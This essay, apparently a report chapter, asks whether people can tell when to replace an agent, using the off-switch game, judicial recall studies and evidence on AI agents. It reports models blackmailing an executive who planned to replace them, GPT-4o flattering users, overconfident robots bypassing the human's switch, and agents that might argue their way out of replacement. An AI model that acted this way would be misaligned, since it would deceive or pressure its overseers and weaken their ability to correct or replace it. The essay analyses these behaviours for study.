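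Their definition of vigilance allows for false alarms. The resident who demands Marta's removal at every meeting is perfectly vigilant, and she will never be stuck with a bad agent for long. But with Ines's figures, replacing every agent costs $10 more on average than replacing none.

### The off-switch game

So far the agent has waited for its principal's decision, but an AI system that knows she makes mistakes might have reason not to wait, even if it wants to serve her interests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human, though it isn't sure what she wants. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately, without consulting her; propose the action and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off; or switch itself off.

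If the person who can switch off a robot always judges its actions correctly, the robot loses nothing by waiting for her decision. She lets it continue when the action is good for her and switches it off when the action is bad. The robot learns what she wants from her decision, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot simply acts, she can expect

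0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Now let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong decision. If the robot refers the action to her, a good action goes ahead when she is right and a bad one when she is wrong, so she can expect

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

She gets 6 if she is never wrong and 5 if she is wrong 10% of the time. If she is wrong 40% of the time, she gets 2, the same as if the robot had never asked. If she decides by tossing a coin, she gets 1, which is worse than having no choice. Because the possible gain and loss are equal here, referral helps only if she is wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. If the robot were 90% sure of its action, referral would help only if she were wrong less than 10% of the time.

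Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not show her a big red off switch. Their result is stricter still when a robot is certain what the human wants, since it should then wait for the human's decision only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. These conclusions don't depend on people making one particular kind of mistake, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error.

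A human who reasons perfectly may still lack the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that if she knows nothing relevant that the AI system doesn't, the system can act without asking her and she will lose nothing. If the system knows nothing that she doesn't, it can always leave the decision to her. In the cases between these, each knows something the other doesn't, as when Ines knows her bakery and her agent knows the insurance market.

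Garber and colleagues illustrate the mixed case with an assistant that has a program for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows only which of the two the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
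| New operating system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the program, the user does best to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, for an average payoff of 1. Her average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the program for the old system without asking and asks only about the one that might crash her computer. She keeps her veto where a mistake would be serious, and because she knows that the assistant asks only in those cases, she can also infer from its question which program it has. Oddly, Garber and colleagues find other cases in which giving the human more information makes it best for the system to defer to her less often.

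The off-switch game is the strongest mathematical support for the sceptics, but it assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human's interests and correctly estimates its chance of being right. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being good and the true figure is 30%. If it acts, the human loses 4 on average. If it refers the action to someone who decides by coin toss, she loses only 2, because the coin stops half of the bad actions. A poor judge is therefore useful against an agent that is wrong often enough. But she needs some judgement to know whether her agent is wrong that often, and an overconfident robot is also the one most likely to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that such a robot will be hard to correct, though one with too little confidence won't be much use.

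### What the right might be worth anyway

Defenders of the right of removal can reply that it works mostly as a deterrent. Marta may get honest bids for the roof because she knows the residents could dismiss her, and if so, their right is valuable even if they never use it. The calculation for Ines didn't include this benefit, because the share of bad agents was fixed at 20% whatever she did.

The threat of removal improves an agent's conduct only if misconduct makes removal more likely. Suppose an agent would gain $15 by cutting a corner, and removal would cost it $100. If Ines acts on a sign that is right 60% of the time, she removes an agent that cuts corners with probability 0.6 and an honest one with probability 0.4. Cutting the corner then adds 0.2 × $100 = $20 to the agent's expected losses, which is enough to deter it. Ines can therefore deter misconduct with a sign too weak to justify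 replacing anyone. This supports the right of removal, but she still needs some judgement, because if she is as likely to dismiss an honest agent as a dishonest one, the threat deters nothing, however much the agent would lose.

She also has to carry out the threat, and acting on such weak evidence costs her $1.20 on average. An agent that understands this may expect her to do nothing. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for stepping in on important matters. Ines has only one agent, so she might have to commit to a written list of grounds for removal. They also say that closer monitoring reliably improves conduct when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. But when the job is to find good options, an agent who expects his principal to overrule him has less reason to look for them. We would need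 evidence, which this arithmetic can't provide, to know how far real officials and AI systems respond to a threat of removal.

A better defence is that people can use the right against serious and obvious failures. Ines doesn't have to be equally good at recognising good and bad agents. Suppose a quarter of bad agents eventually do something nobody could miss, such as ordering half a tonne of flour from a stranger, and good agents never do. If she replaces only those, she saves $70 each time, and the right is worth 0.2 × 0.25 × $70 = $3.50. Perfect judgement would make it worth $14. The right isn't empty, because she gets a quarter of the benefit with no expertise.

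She remains exposed to the other three-quarters of bad agents, whose records are clean. A year without an obvious failure lowers the chance that her agent is bad only from 20% to about 16%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a fallible human is kind to this defence, because it makes her less likely to err when more is at stake. The probability that she lets an action go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

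where *U* is what the action is worth to her and *β* measures how unreliable she is. If *β* is 10, she lets through an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −50 less than 1% of the time. This is plausible for flour, since the bigger the mistaken order, the harder it is to overlook. It is not plausible for insurance. An exclusion for water damage could be the most expensive mistake her agent ever makes, and she might not see it until the bakery floods.

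Governments try to make more failures visible. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) notes that politicians and courts can't supervise every official act, so democracies rely on rules, records, reviews and ways to challenge decisions. It also warns that when AI-assisted decisions follow stable criteria, later political leaders can study those criteria from inside the state and look for their limits. Someone who knows which decisions trigger a review can avoid one by stopping just short of them.

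An ignorant principal can sometimes use formal authority to get information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one of the projects would harm the principal and she doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Ines could likewise refuse to buy any policy until the agent shows her, in the insurer's own words, that it covers the losses that most often ruin bakeries. This works only if the agent can produce proof she can check. It also relies more on her veto than on her right of removal, though the threat of removal gives the agent a reason to comply.

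A formal right is poor evidence of who has the power, though a principal might value the right of removal as a mark of who is in charge even if they gain nothing from it in practice. British laws still need the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708, and few people think that the King runs the country. Soviet voters could legally recall deputies whom the party controlled. If Ines's agent can do as it pleases because she can't tell what it is doing, it has much of the arbitrary power that republican theorists object to, even if she could dismiss it tomorrow. Their argument therefore supports helping her judge the agent as much as it supports giving her the right to remove it.

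Formal authority can also determine who is liable for harm. According to Aghion and Tirole, legal writers favour holding a principal responsible for harm to outsiders if she had the power to intervene and her agent can't afford the damages. Some of them now want liability to depend on real authority as well, so that a parent company with a few subsidiaries would be liable for more than one with too many to watch. An AI agent has no money of its own. If Ines's agent cheats a supplier, her formal authority may therefore benefit the supplier more than her, because she could owe compensation for something she had no way of noticing.

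Her best reason to keep a right she can't use well now is that she may be able to later. An accountant might join the bakery, or a newspaper might expose the company behind the agent. If there is a 10% chance that in the coming year she will get a sign that is right 90% of the time, the right is worth only about a dollar to her today, but keeping it costs her nothing.

The city council has much more at stake, but it may be losing its chance to remove a bad system. Each year that the housing system makes the decisions, fewer people remain who could recognise a bad one or do the work if the council switched it off. This makes the system harder to judge and more expensive to replace. If switching comes to cost half as much as a bad system costs the city, as in the last column of the table, even a warning that is right 90% of the time will not be worth acting on.

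## Does the threat of removal improve conduct?

Officials respond to the threat of removal, and the clearest evidence comes from judges who never faced a recall themselves. Defenders of recall say the threat keeps agents faithful, while critics say agents learn to avoid whatever their principals are likely to notice, which may be a small part of the job.

### California's judges after the campaign against Persky

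In 2016 Aaron Persky, an elected judge in Santa Clara County, California, sentenced Brock Turner, a former Stanford swimmer, to six months in jail for sexually assaulting an unconscious woman. Turner could have gone to prison for 14 years. The victim's statement to the court spread online, and Michele Dauber, a Stanford law professor, soon launched a campaign to recall the judge. Voters removed him on 5 June 2018. According to Ballotpedia's *Aaron Persky*, no California judge had been recalled since 1932.

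Persky had broken no law. LaDoris Cordell, a retired judge from the same county who campaigned against the recall, points out in The Emancipator (2023) that he had followed the probation department's recommendation and that the state's commission on judicial performance found no evidence of bias. Under rules like Britain's, he would not have faced a petition. But California requires no grounds for a recall, so other judges could reasonably conclude that one lawful but unpopular sentence might end their careers.

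Gordon and Yntiso tested whether those other judges changed their sentencing in *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022). They used court records from six California counties, covering nearly 20,000 sentences handed down by more than 150 judges between 2015 and 2018. They also had arrest records for some of the defendants. Their earlier draft, *A Silent Corrupting Force?* (2020), covered more than 22,000 sentences.

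Gordon and Yntiso checked whether sentences suddenly got longer at each important event in the recall campaign. The crimes and defendants that reach a court don't usually change much from one week to the next, so the cases themselves are unlikely to explain a sudden increase.

Average sentences rose by about 30% at the announcement. Further tests suggested that the rise reflected a change in the judges' behavior and not only in prosecutors' tactics. Cordell reports that over the next 45 days the increase added 88 to 403 years of imprisonment in the six counties and an estimated 773 to 2,442 years across the state.

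When voters removed Persky two years later, there was no such jump. Gordon and Yntiso think the announcement had already changed what judges believed about their political situation. If so, a threat can have most of its effect before anybody carries it out. But the test would miss a slow change, so judges may still have drifted in either direction after the vote.

The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from that of the public anger that produced it, since the two began almost together. Some judges may have feared bad publicity more than a recall, or sincerely decided that courts were too easy on sexual assault. But The New Yorker's *Revisiting the Brock Turner Case* (2023) reports that sentences for nonsexual crimes accounted for most of the increase, which fear explains better than a change of heart about sexual assault. During the campaign, Cordell met many judges who were afraid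 of becoming targets, and CalMatters' *Judging the judges* (2016) describes one who withdrew a plea offer after the Turner case.

The pressure also didn't target the defendants the campaign had in mind. Dauber had argued that judges use their discretion to favour defendants like Turner, while poor and minority defendants get long sentences. Judges responded by lengthening sentences across the board, without reducing racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants therefore served a disproportionate share of the extra time.

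### Why voters hear about lenient sentences

*Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) explains why a judge who fears her voters is more likely to become harsher than to become more careful about every kind of mistake. Voters know almost nothing about what trial judges do, so they depend on reporters, police unions, victims' groups or others to point out mistakes. If a judge releases a man early and he commits another crime, the story makes the news. If she keeps a man in prison too long, he will say so, but so do nearly all prisoners, and proof that a punishment was wrong tends to emerge years later.

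Suppose a judge can't tell whether a robber deserves two years or four, and thinks the two equally likely. Voters have a 5% chance of hearing about a sentence that is too short and a 0.5% chance of hearing about one that is too long, and she will lose her job if they hear about either. A two-year sentence then carries a 2.5% risk of removal and a four-year sentence a 0.25% risk, so she will choose four years in every doubtful case. She will still be wrong half the time, as she would be if she always chose two, but voters will be less likely to hear about her mistakes.

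Huber and Gordon tested this explanation in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. They predicted that judges would become harsher as the vote approached, whether they had been lenient or harsh before. If judges were merely moving towards their voters' opinions, the harshest ones should become milder instead. Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery, and found that sentences grew longer as the vote approached. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect.

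Pennsylvania's judges rarely lose these votes, but they may still fear losing. Huber and Gordon argue that if the threat of removal worked perfectly, no judge would ever be removed, because they would all behave in ways that avoided it. A judge who always wins may therefore be ignoring the voters completely or obeying them completely. The effect isn't universal, however. Sentencing records from ten states show little sign of an election cycle outside the few states that earlier studies had covered.

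Huber and Gordon also describe an experiment in which people read about a criminal case and said what they thought of the sentence. Almost all of those who read a newspaper story wanted a harsher sentence. Far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the judge had been too lenient. The judges in California and Pennsylvania were therefore under pressure from voters, many of whom might have changed their minds if they had sat through the trial.

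### When harsher sentences count as worse judging

None of this proves that the judges got worse. Gordon (2024) warns against treating longer sentences as a failure in themselves, because people disagree about how long sentences should be. Someone who thinks courts are too soft could use his findings to argue for more frequent elections. The threat is harder to defend where it makes judges treat similar people differently. A Californian judge was likely to give a robber a longer sentence a week after the campaign began than she would have given for a similar robbery a week before it.

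Gordon gives an example of unambiguous harm from Kansas, where some districts choose judges in partisan elections and others appoint them, then hold yes-or-no votes on keeping them. The two groups sentence similarly early in their terms, but the judges who face partisan elections become harsher as those elections approach. Research that Gordon cites found that all of the extra punishment fell on Black defendants, a result that few people who want judges to listen to voters would support.

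Gordon says an official "panders" when she does what voters want, knowing that they would want something else if they had the facts. Whether she panders depends partly on how soon voters will learn those facts. Suppose a judge's job is worth $100,000 to her, and she would give up $10,000 to impose the sentence she thinks right. That sentence is short, and imposing it will raise her chance of removal by 20 percentage points unless voters learn the details before the next election. If they have no chance of learning the details, the short sentence has an expected cost to her of $20,000, so she panders. If there is a 60% chance that they will, the expected cost is only $8,000, so she imposes the short sentence.

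The threat of removal is equally strong in both cases, but it does less damage in the second because the voters will probably be able to judge her by the time they decide. An agent choosing insurance for Ines is closer to the first case, because Ines won't soon learn how good the policy is.

### Taiwan's 31 recalls

When parties organise recalls, voters may not be judging the official's conduct. After Taiwan's 2024 election, the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally could outvote the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in the legislature. Civic groups, with the DPP's support, then petitioned to remove KMT legislators, whom they accused of weakening the government and favouring Beijing. KMT supporters started petitions against DPP legislators too, but none of those reached a vote. Twenty-four KMT legislators faced recall votes on 26 July 2025, and seven more did on 23 August.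 All 31 kept their seats.

Voters in Taiwan can remove a legislator only if the votes for removal outnumber the votes against and equal at least 25% of the district's registered voters. In a district with 240,000 registered voters, at least 60,000 must vote for removal. The legislator would stay if 55,000 voted for removal and 30,000 against, because support is below the threshold, or if 70,000 voted for and 80,000 against, because most votes opposed removal.

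This rule makes a boycott less useful than it was to Warsaw's mayor. If 60,000 people vote to remove a Taiwanese legislator, the legislator's supporters have to outvote them, because staying at home doesn't cancel those votes. The result is therefore a better guide to what the district's voters want.

A recall vote is still a poor guide to whether the legislator did her job well. The 31 legislators had different records but belonged to the same party, and removing enough of them could have changed control of the legislature. A voter might have voted to remove a legislator she admired to help the DPP, or to keep one she thought useless to stop it. Others may have disliked the idea of reversing an election after eighteen months. The votes do show that a party can't count on recall to undo an election, even with a national campaign behind it. KMT legislators also learned from the votes that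 they could follow their party's line and keep their seats.

Zhu (2023), in *Incentive Effect of Legislative Recall Elections*, tried to find out whether the threat of recall changes how legislators behave. He used an earlier Taiwanese reform that made recall a credible threat for one group of legislators but not for another, and compared how often governing-party members in each group voted against their party. The two groups' voting was already following different trends before the reform, so he could not tell whether any later difference was due to the threat of recall.

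### Mayors in Peru and Japan

Peru has used recall far more than almost any other country. In the 2010 term, 20% of its mayors faced a recall vote and a quarter of those lost office (Artiles et al., 2021, *Accountability, Political Capture and Selection into Politics*). If the threat of recall improves conduct anywhere, it should do so in Peru, provided that bad mayors face a greater risk of recall than good ones.

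Haman (2021), in *Recall Elections*, examined who started these recalls in all 1,113 cases in which a mayor faced a vote between 1997 and 2013. He found that 74.4% of the organisers had run for office or belonged to a political party. As in Colombia, people with a political interest in the outcome do much of the organising. Recall votes were more common where the mayor had won narrowly, which is also where a defeated rival has the best chance of winning a new election.

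Haman then measured performance by how much a mayor invested in the first year, compared with the two years before, and by how much of the budget the town spent. Officials in Peru often fail to spend the money they have, so an unspent budget can be a sign of poor administration. Neither measure affected whether a mayor faced a recall or lost one. Incompetent mayors were in no more danger than competent ones, so the threat gave mayors no reason to improve.

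Other research on Peru is more favourable. Holland and Incio's *Imperfect Recall* (2019) also finds that narrow winners face more recalls, and reports the same for women, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recall punishes bad work. But it finds that voters do consider performance once a recall reaches the ballot. Holland and Incio conclude that recall gives mayors only a weak incentive to do better, and that its design matters. For example, defeated politicians organised fewer recalls after a reform changed who would succeed the mayor.

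Porras-Mendoza, Hankla and Martinez-Vazquez found a clearer benefit in *Electoral Accountability and Fiscal Federalism* (2021). Peruvian mayors who managed waste collection and education more effectively were less likely to lose a recall vote and more likely to win the next election. This makes sense because anyone can see uncollected rubbish, while few residents know what share of the budget their town has spent. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since Holland and Incio also used budget spending as a measure and still found that voters responded to performance. But it fits the evidence from MakerDAO, where lenders who could check a token's price rewarded delegates for voting well.

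In Japan, people began 1,527 recall petitions between 1947 and 2014, and 485 led to binding votes. Zhu summarises the research on them as evidence of limited accountability. A 2009 vote in the city of Choshi shows how a recall can respond to a real decision without settling whether the mayor was competent. Mayor Toshiaki Okano had decided to close the municipal hospital. The Japan Times' *Voters incensed about hospital closing kick out Choshi mayor* (2009) reports that 23,405 people signed the petition, and that he lost by 20,958 votes to 11,590. Everybody in Choshi could see that the hospital was closing, but it was much harder to tell whether the city could have afforded to keep it open. Okano said afterwards that he still thought he had been right.

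We can't tell from the number of recalls whether the threat works. Zhu points out that some researchers treat frequent recalls as a sign that voters are holding politicians to account, while others think recall is a last resort that should rarely be used. Japan has had almost no new petitions in recent years, which could mean that its mayors are behaving better or that its voters have lost interest.

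### How the pressure reaches an AI model

A judge becomes harsher because she wants to keep her job. An AI model has no salary, reputation or career, and Ines doesn't change the model behind her agent by threatening to cancel it. The threat of removal can therefore improve AI agents mainly by influencing the people who build them.

Part of the pressure comes during training. Developers have people, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred one. This removes unpopular habits before anyone uses the agent, whether or not the model fears anything. If the evaluators mark down answers that contradict them, the model will contradict people less often, including when those people are wrong.

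Users add to the pressure by choosing among agents. When Ines cancels hers, that agent learns nothing, but the company behind it loses a customer. If thousands of bakers leave for a rival, the company will want to know why and will probably change its instructions or its model. The developer has revenue to lose and can look ahead, so it resembles the Californian judges much more closely than the model does. It can also learn what drives customers away by watching a competitor lose them, without losing its own.

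These pressures combined in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. This had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

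Users complained loudly about the flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days. A defender of removal could fairly count this as a success, since the public noticed a fault and the developer fixed it far faster than any electorate could have removed a mayor. But people noticed because the flattery was ridiculous, and the same users had helped to cause it by rewarding milder flattery in individual answers.

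Milder flattery is harder to resist, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

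If those participants had been choosing which model to replace, many would have dismissed the better adviser. However, the experiments measured only what people said they would do, and advice about a quarrel is harder to judge than an order for flour, which can soon be judged by the bread. The results for these 2025 models may become outdated, but the finding about people is less likely to, because evaluators who like agreement will also reward it in newer models.

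Like the voters, Ines has a blind spot. She notices when her agent is slow, asks too many questions or tells her she has made a mistake, but not when an insurance policy excludes water damage. If customers like her decide which agents stay in use, developers have much more reason to build agents that are quick, confident and agreeable than agents that read insurance policies carefully.

### Where the comparison with judges fails

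The threat of removal pulled the Californian judges away from views they already held about sentencing, and a judge who feels safe again can return to the sentences she thinks right. A model may have no better judgement to return to when the pressure eases, because approval can shape its habits from the start. If it has learned to please people, it will go on doing so even for a user who would never replace it.

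The effects of public pressure also spread differently. In California, more than 150 judges each decided how to respond, and some may have ignored the campaign. A developer that retrains one model changes the agents of everyone who uses it, including people who were happy with the old one. A bad response is therefore more damaging, but also easier to reverse, as OpenAI showed.

Some models act as if they had something to lose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. The models read that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair, and many of them tried to blackmail him. Those models are old now, and the scenario was designed to leave them few other options. Still, it directly tested how an agent acts when it learns that it is about to be replaced, and the threat made its conduct worse.

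A developer can put the same question to a model a thousand times, changing only what the user seems to want to hear, and train the model to stop changing its answer. Courts lack this advantage, because nobody can send the same robber before the same judge twice, once with an election coming and once without. Such training can make an agent more consistent, but the agent may still give everyone the same bad advice about insurance. To correct that, the developer needs evaluators who can tell a good policy from a bad one, because it can't learn the difference from Ines's ratings.

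## Can principals tell when an AI agent should be replaced?

How well Ines can judge her agent varies with the task, and depends mostly on how soon she sees the result and whether she can recognise a bad one. She knows whether the flour arrived, for example, but can't tell a good insurance policy from a bad one.

### Results that come soon, late or never

When the agent orders flour, Ines learns within days what it cost and how the bread turned out. When it chooses her insurance, she may not find out for years whether the policy pays. She will never be able to assess some results. Suppose her oven breaks down and the agent hires a firm that replaces the control board for $900. The oven works again, but a $15 fuse might have fixed it just as well, and she can't tell from the working oven whether the $900 repair was necessary.

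Economists call a repair like this a credence good, because the customer has to take the expert's word for what she needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) explains that sellers in these markets can use what they know to take advantage of their customers.

| Kind of result | When Ines can judge it | Work of this kind that AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and measurable | Within days | Ordering supplies, booking travel, writing software that has to pass tests |
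| Late | After months or years | Advice on money, diet, careers and insurance |
| Credence good | Never, without an expert | Advice on medical treatment, legal problems and repairs |

AI systems already do a lot of work in all three rows. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in February that one coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the changes that programmers save on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. But most messages to ChatGPT are requests for information or practical guidance, according to research cited by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They point out that people usually ask about things they don't already know, and that many personal or political questions are never settled.

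*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes language models spreading rapidly across the main credence goods fields. It also cites earlier experiments in which making experts liable for bad service was the only arrangement that reliably kept such markets going. Customers' freedom to choose another expert next time was not enough.

The early and late results of the same job can differ. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools wrote much more code but didn't release a matching amount of new software. A manager would be pleased with such an agent after counting lines of code, but might not be after waiting to count releases.

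### Sharks, floods and the price of flour

Even a quick result can mislead Ines if the agent didn't cause it. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether voters make this mistake. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) found that voters regularly punish governments for events they can't control, such as droughts, floods and shark attacks. Their most famous example is from New Jersey in 1916, where they concluded that fatal shark attacks along the shore cost Woodrow Wilson votes when he stood for re-election a few months later.

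The evidence that shark attacks affect elections is weak. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. They also reanalysed the New Jersey results. Neighbouring coastal counties tend to swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so each county adds less evidence than it seems to. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, Achen and Bartels put the chance of seeing such a large effect in New Jersey by luck at about 1%, while Fowler and Hall think it is closer to 32%.

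In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that their critics had ignored the politics of the period and made statistical mistakes of their own. Even if Achen and Bartels are right about New Jersey, an effect that appears in one state in one year is weak evidence about voters in general.

The evidence from droughts and floods is harder to dismiss, but it may not show that voters are foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside an official's control can change how even perfectly rational voters vote, because the events give them a chance to learn about the official. A flood, for example, shows voters whether their mayor maintained the drains.

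Ines can learn about her agent in the same way. If a poor harvest raises flour prices by 20%, she shouldn't blame the agent for that increase. But if other bakeries paid 20% more that month and she paid 35% more, the harvest explains only part of her increase. A study of MakerDAO made a similar adjustment by comparing the MakerDAO token with the wider market.

Better judgement by the principal doesn't guarantee a better agent, however. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, stress that politicians adapt to how voters behave, so better-informed voters can get worse government. If bakers learn to compare flour prices and nothing else, the company behind the agent has a reason to make it buy cheap flour.

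### Programmers who felt faster than they were

To decide whether an agent is worth keeping, Ines has to compare it with an alternative, such as another agent or doing the work herself. People can get that comparison badly wrong even in a field they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real jobs on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each job was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

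Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their jobs took by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but the jobs had taken 19% longer with AI.

The programmers in the trial could tell whether the finished code was good, since other programmers usually reviewed it, but not how long the same job would have taken without AI, because they never did the same job twice. Economists and AI researchers were even further off, predicting that AI would save close to 40% of the time. The tools in the trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it measured is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still hard to judge how a job would have gone without the newer tools.

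METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. Those returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits about 4% less, though both results are also consistent with no change. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

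The more a principal relies on an agent, the less often she does the work any other way. Her basis for comparison gets older, which makes it harder to decide whether to replace the agent.

Self-reports don't reliably show how much AI helps. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and both had exaggerated.

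People make similar mistakes about simple tasks. In three studies with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them. Using AI made participants more likely to use it again and reinforced their overestimate of the time it saved.

A fair comparison is possible if someone sets it up in advance. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a result that didn't depend on how fast participants felt they were working.

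A principal with expertise can also test agents on her own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks its staff do. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own ranking of AI capabilities. But such testing is getting harder even for specialists, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report of the abilities they track in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

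### How often people accept wrong answers

Ines has much less evidence for judging her agent when it advises her about insurance. Jones and colleagues tested what people do in a similar position. They gave students short questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss some of their answers with an AI adviser. The students didn't know that the adviser had instructions to argue either for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always tried to talk students out of a correct answer they felt sure about.

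| | Persuaded by an adviser that had been right four times | Persuaded by an adviser that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who didn't | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers quickly learned which adviser to distrust. Those who didn't see them gave in to the bad adviser about as often as to the good one. The difference between the two rates, 38% and 48%, could easily be due to chance.

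If we treat rejecting the advice as a rough sign of wanting a new adviser, students who saw the answers would have removed the bad adviser 79% of the time and the good one 33% of the time. A warning that accurate is only just worth acting on, by the earlier calculation for Ines's agent. Students who didn't see the answers would have removed the bad adviser 52% of the time and the good one 62% of the time, which is no better than chance.

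Some prior knowledge helps people tell whether an adviser is right. In two other experiments, the adviser's first conversation with each student was about a question the student felt sure of. When the adviser disagreed with the student, it changed the student's mind 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students felt unsure, the adviser was not clearly more persuasive when it was right.

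These advisers ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and unlike ordinary agents, they had instructions to mislead. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but a user who doesn't know the subject and never sees the right answer would still struggle to spot those that remain.

AI advice seems to discourage people from admitting that they know nothing about a subject. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it.

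In another study, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised the AI group's share only to 17%. The study doesn't show how often AI agents mislead people, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked the questions to make the AI fail. But it suggests that when an agent is wrong, having money at stake protects its principal only a little.

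An agent's own confidence can make it even harder for principals to tell when to replace it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which tested AI help with fact-checking, found that participants' confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI system was than on whether it was right.

### Could an agent talk its way out of being replaced?

Suppose Ines asks her agent whether she should replace it. The results of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggest that she should be careful about having that conversation. In text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, including four world champions. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking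 to the various groups of humans. The study didn't test conversations in which an agent discusses its own replacement.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make, about 37 per conversation. Listeners were poor at noticing which claims were false. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relationship.

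An agent defending its own record would also have far more information about that record than Ines does, and could choose which orders to mention. It might flatter her, the tactic Jones and colleagues found most closely associated with success. The company that sells the agent could also put a sales pitch in the agent's standing instructions, to be used on anyone who mentions cancelling.

But Ines has invoices and bank records, and an argument about flour is easier to check than one about national policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the systems lost their advantage over specially coached debaters, so Ines could ask for the agent's case in fifty words. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, so she could delay her decision, although nobody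 measured whether a week is long enough. It would be safer still to go through the records and decide before asking the agent anything.

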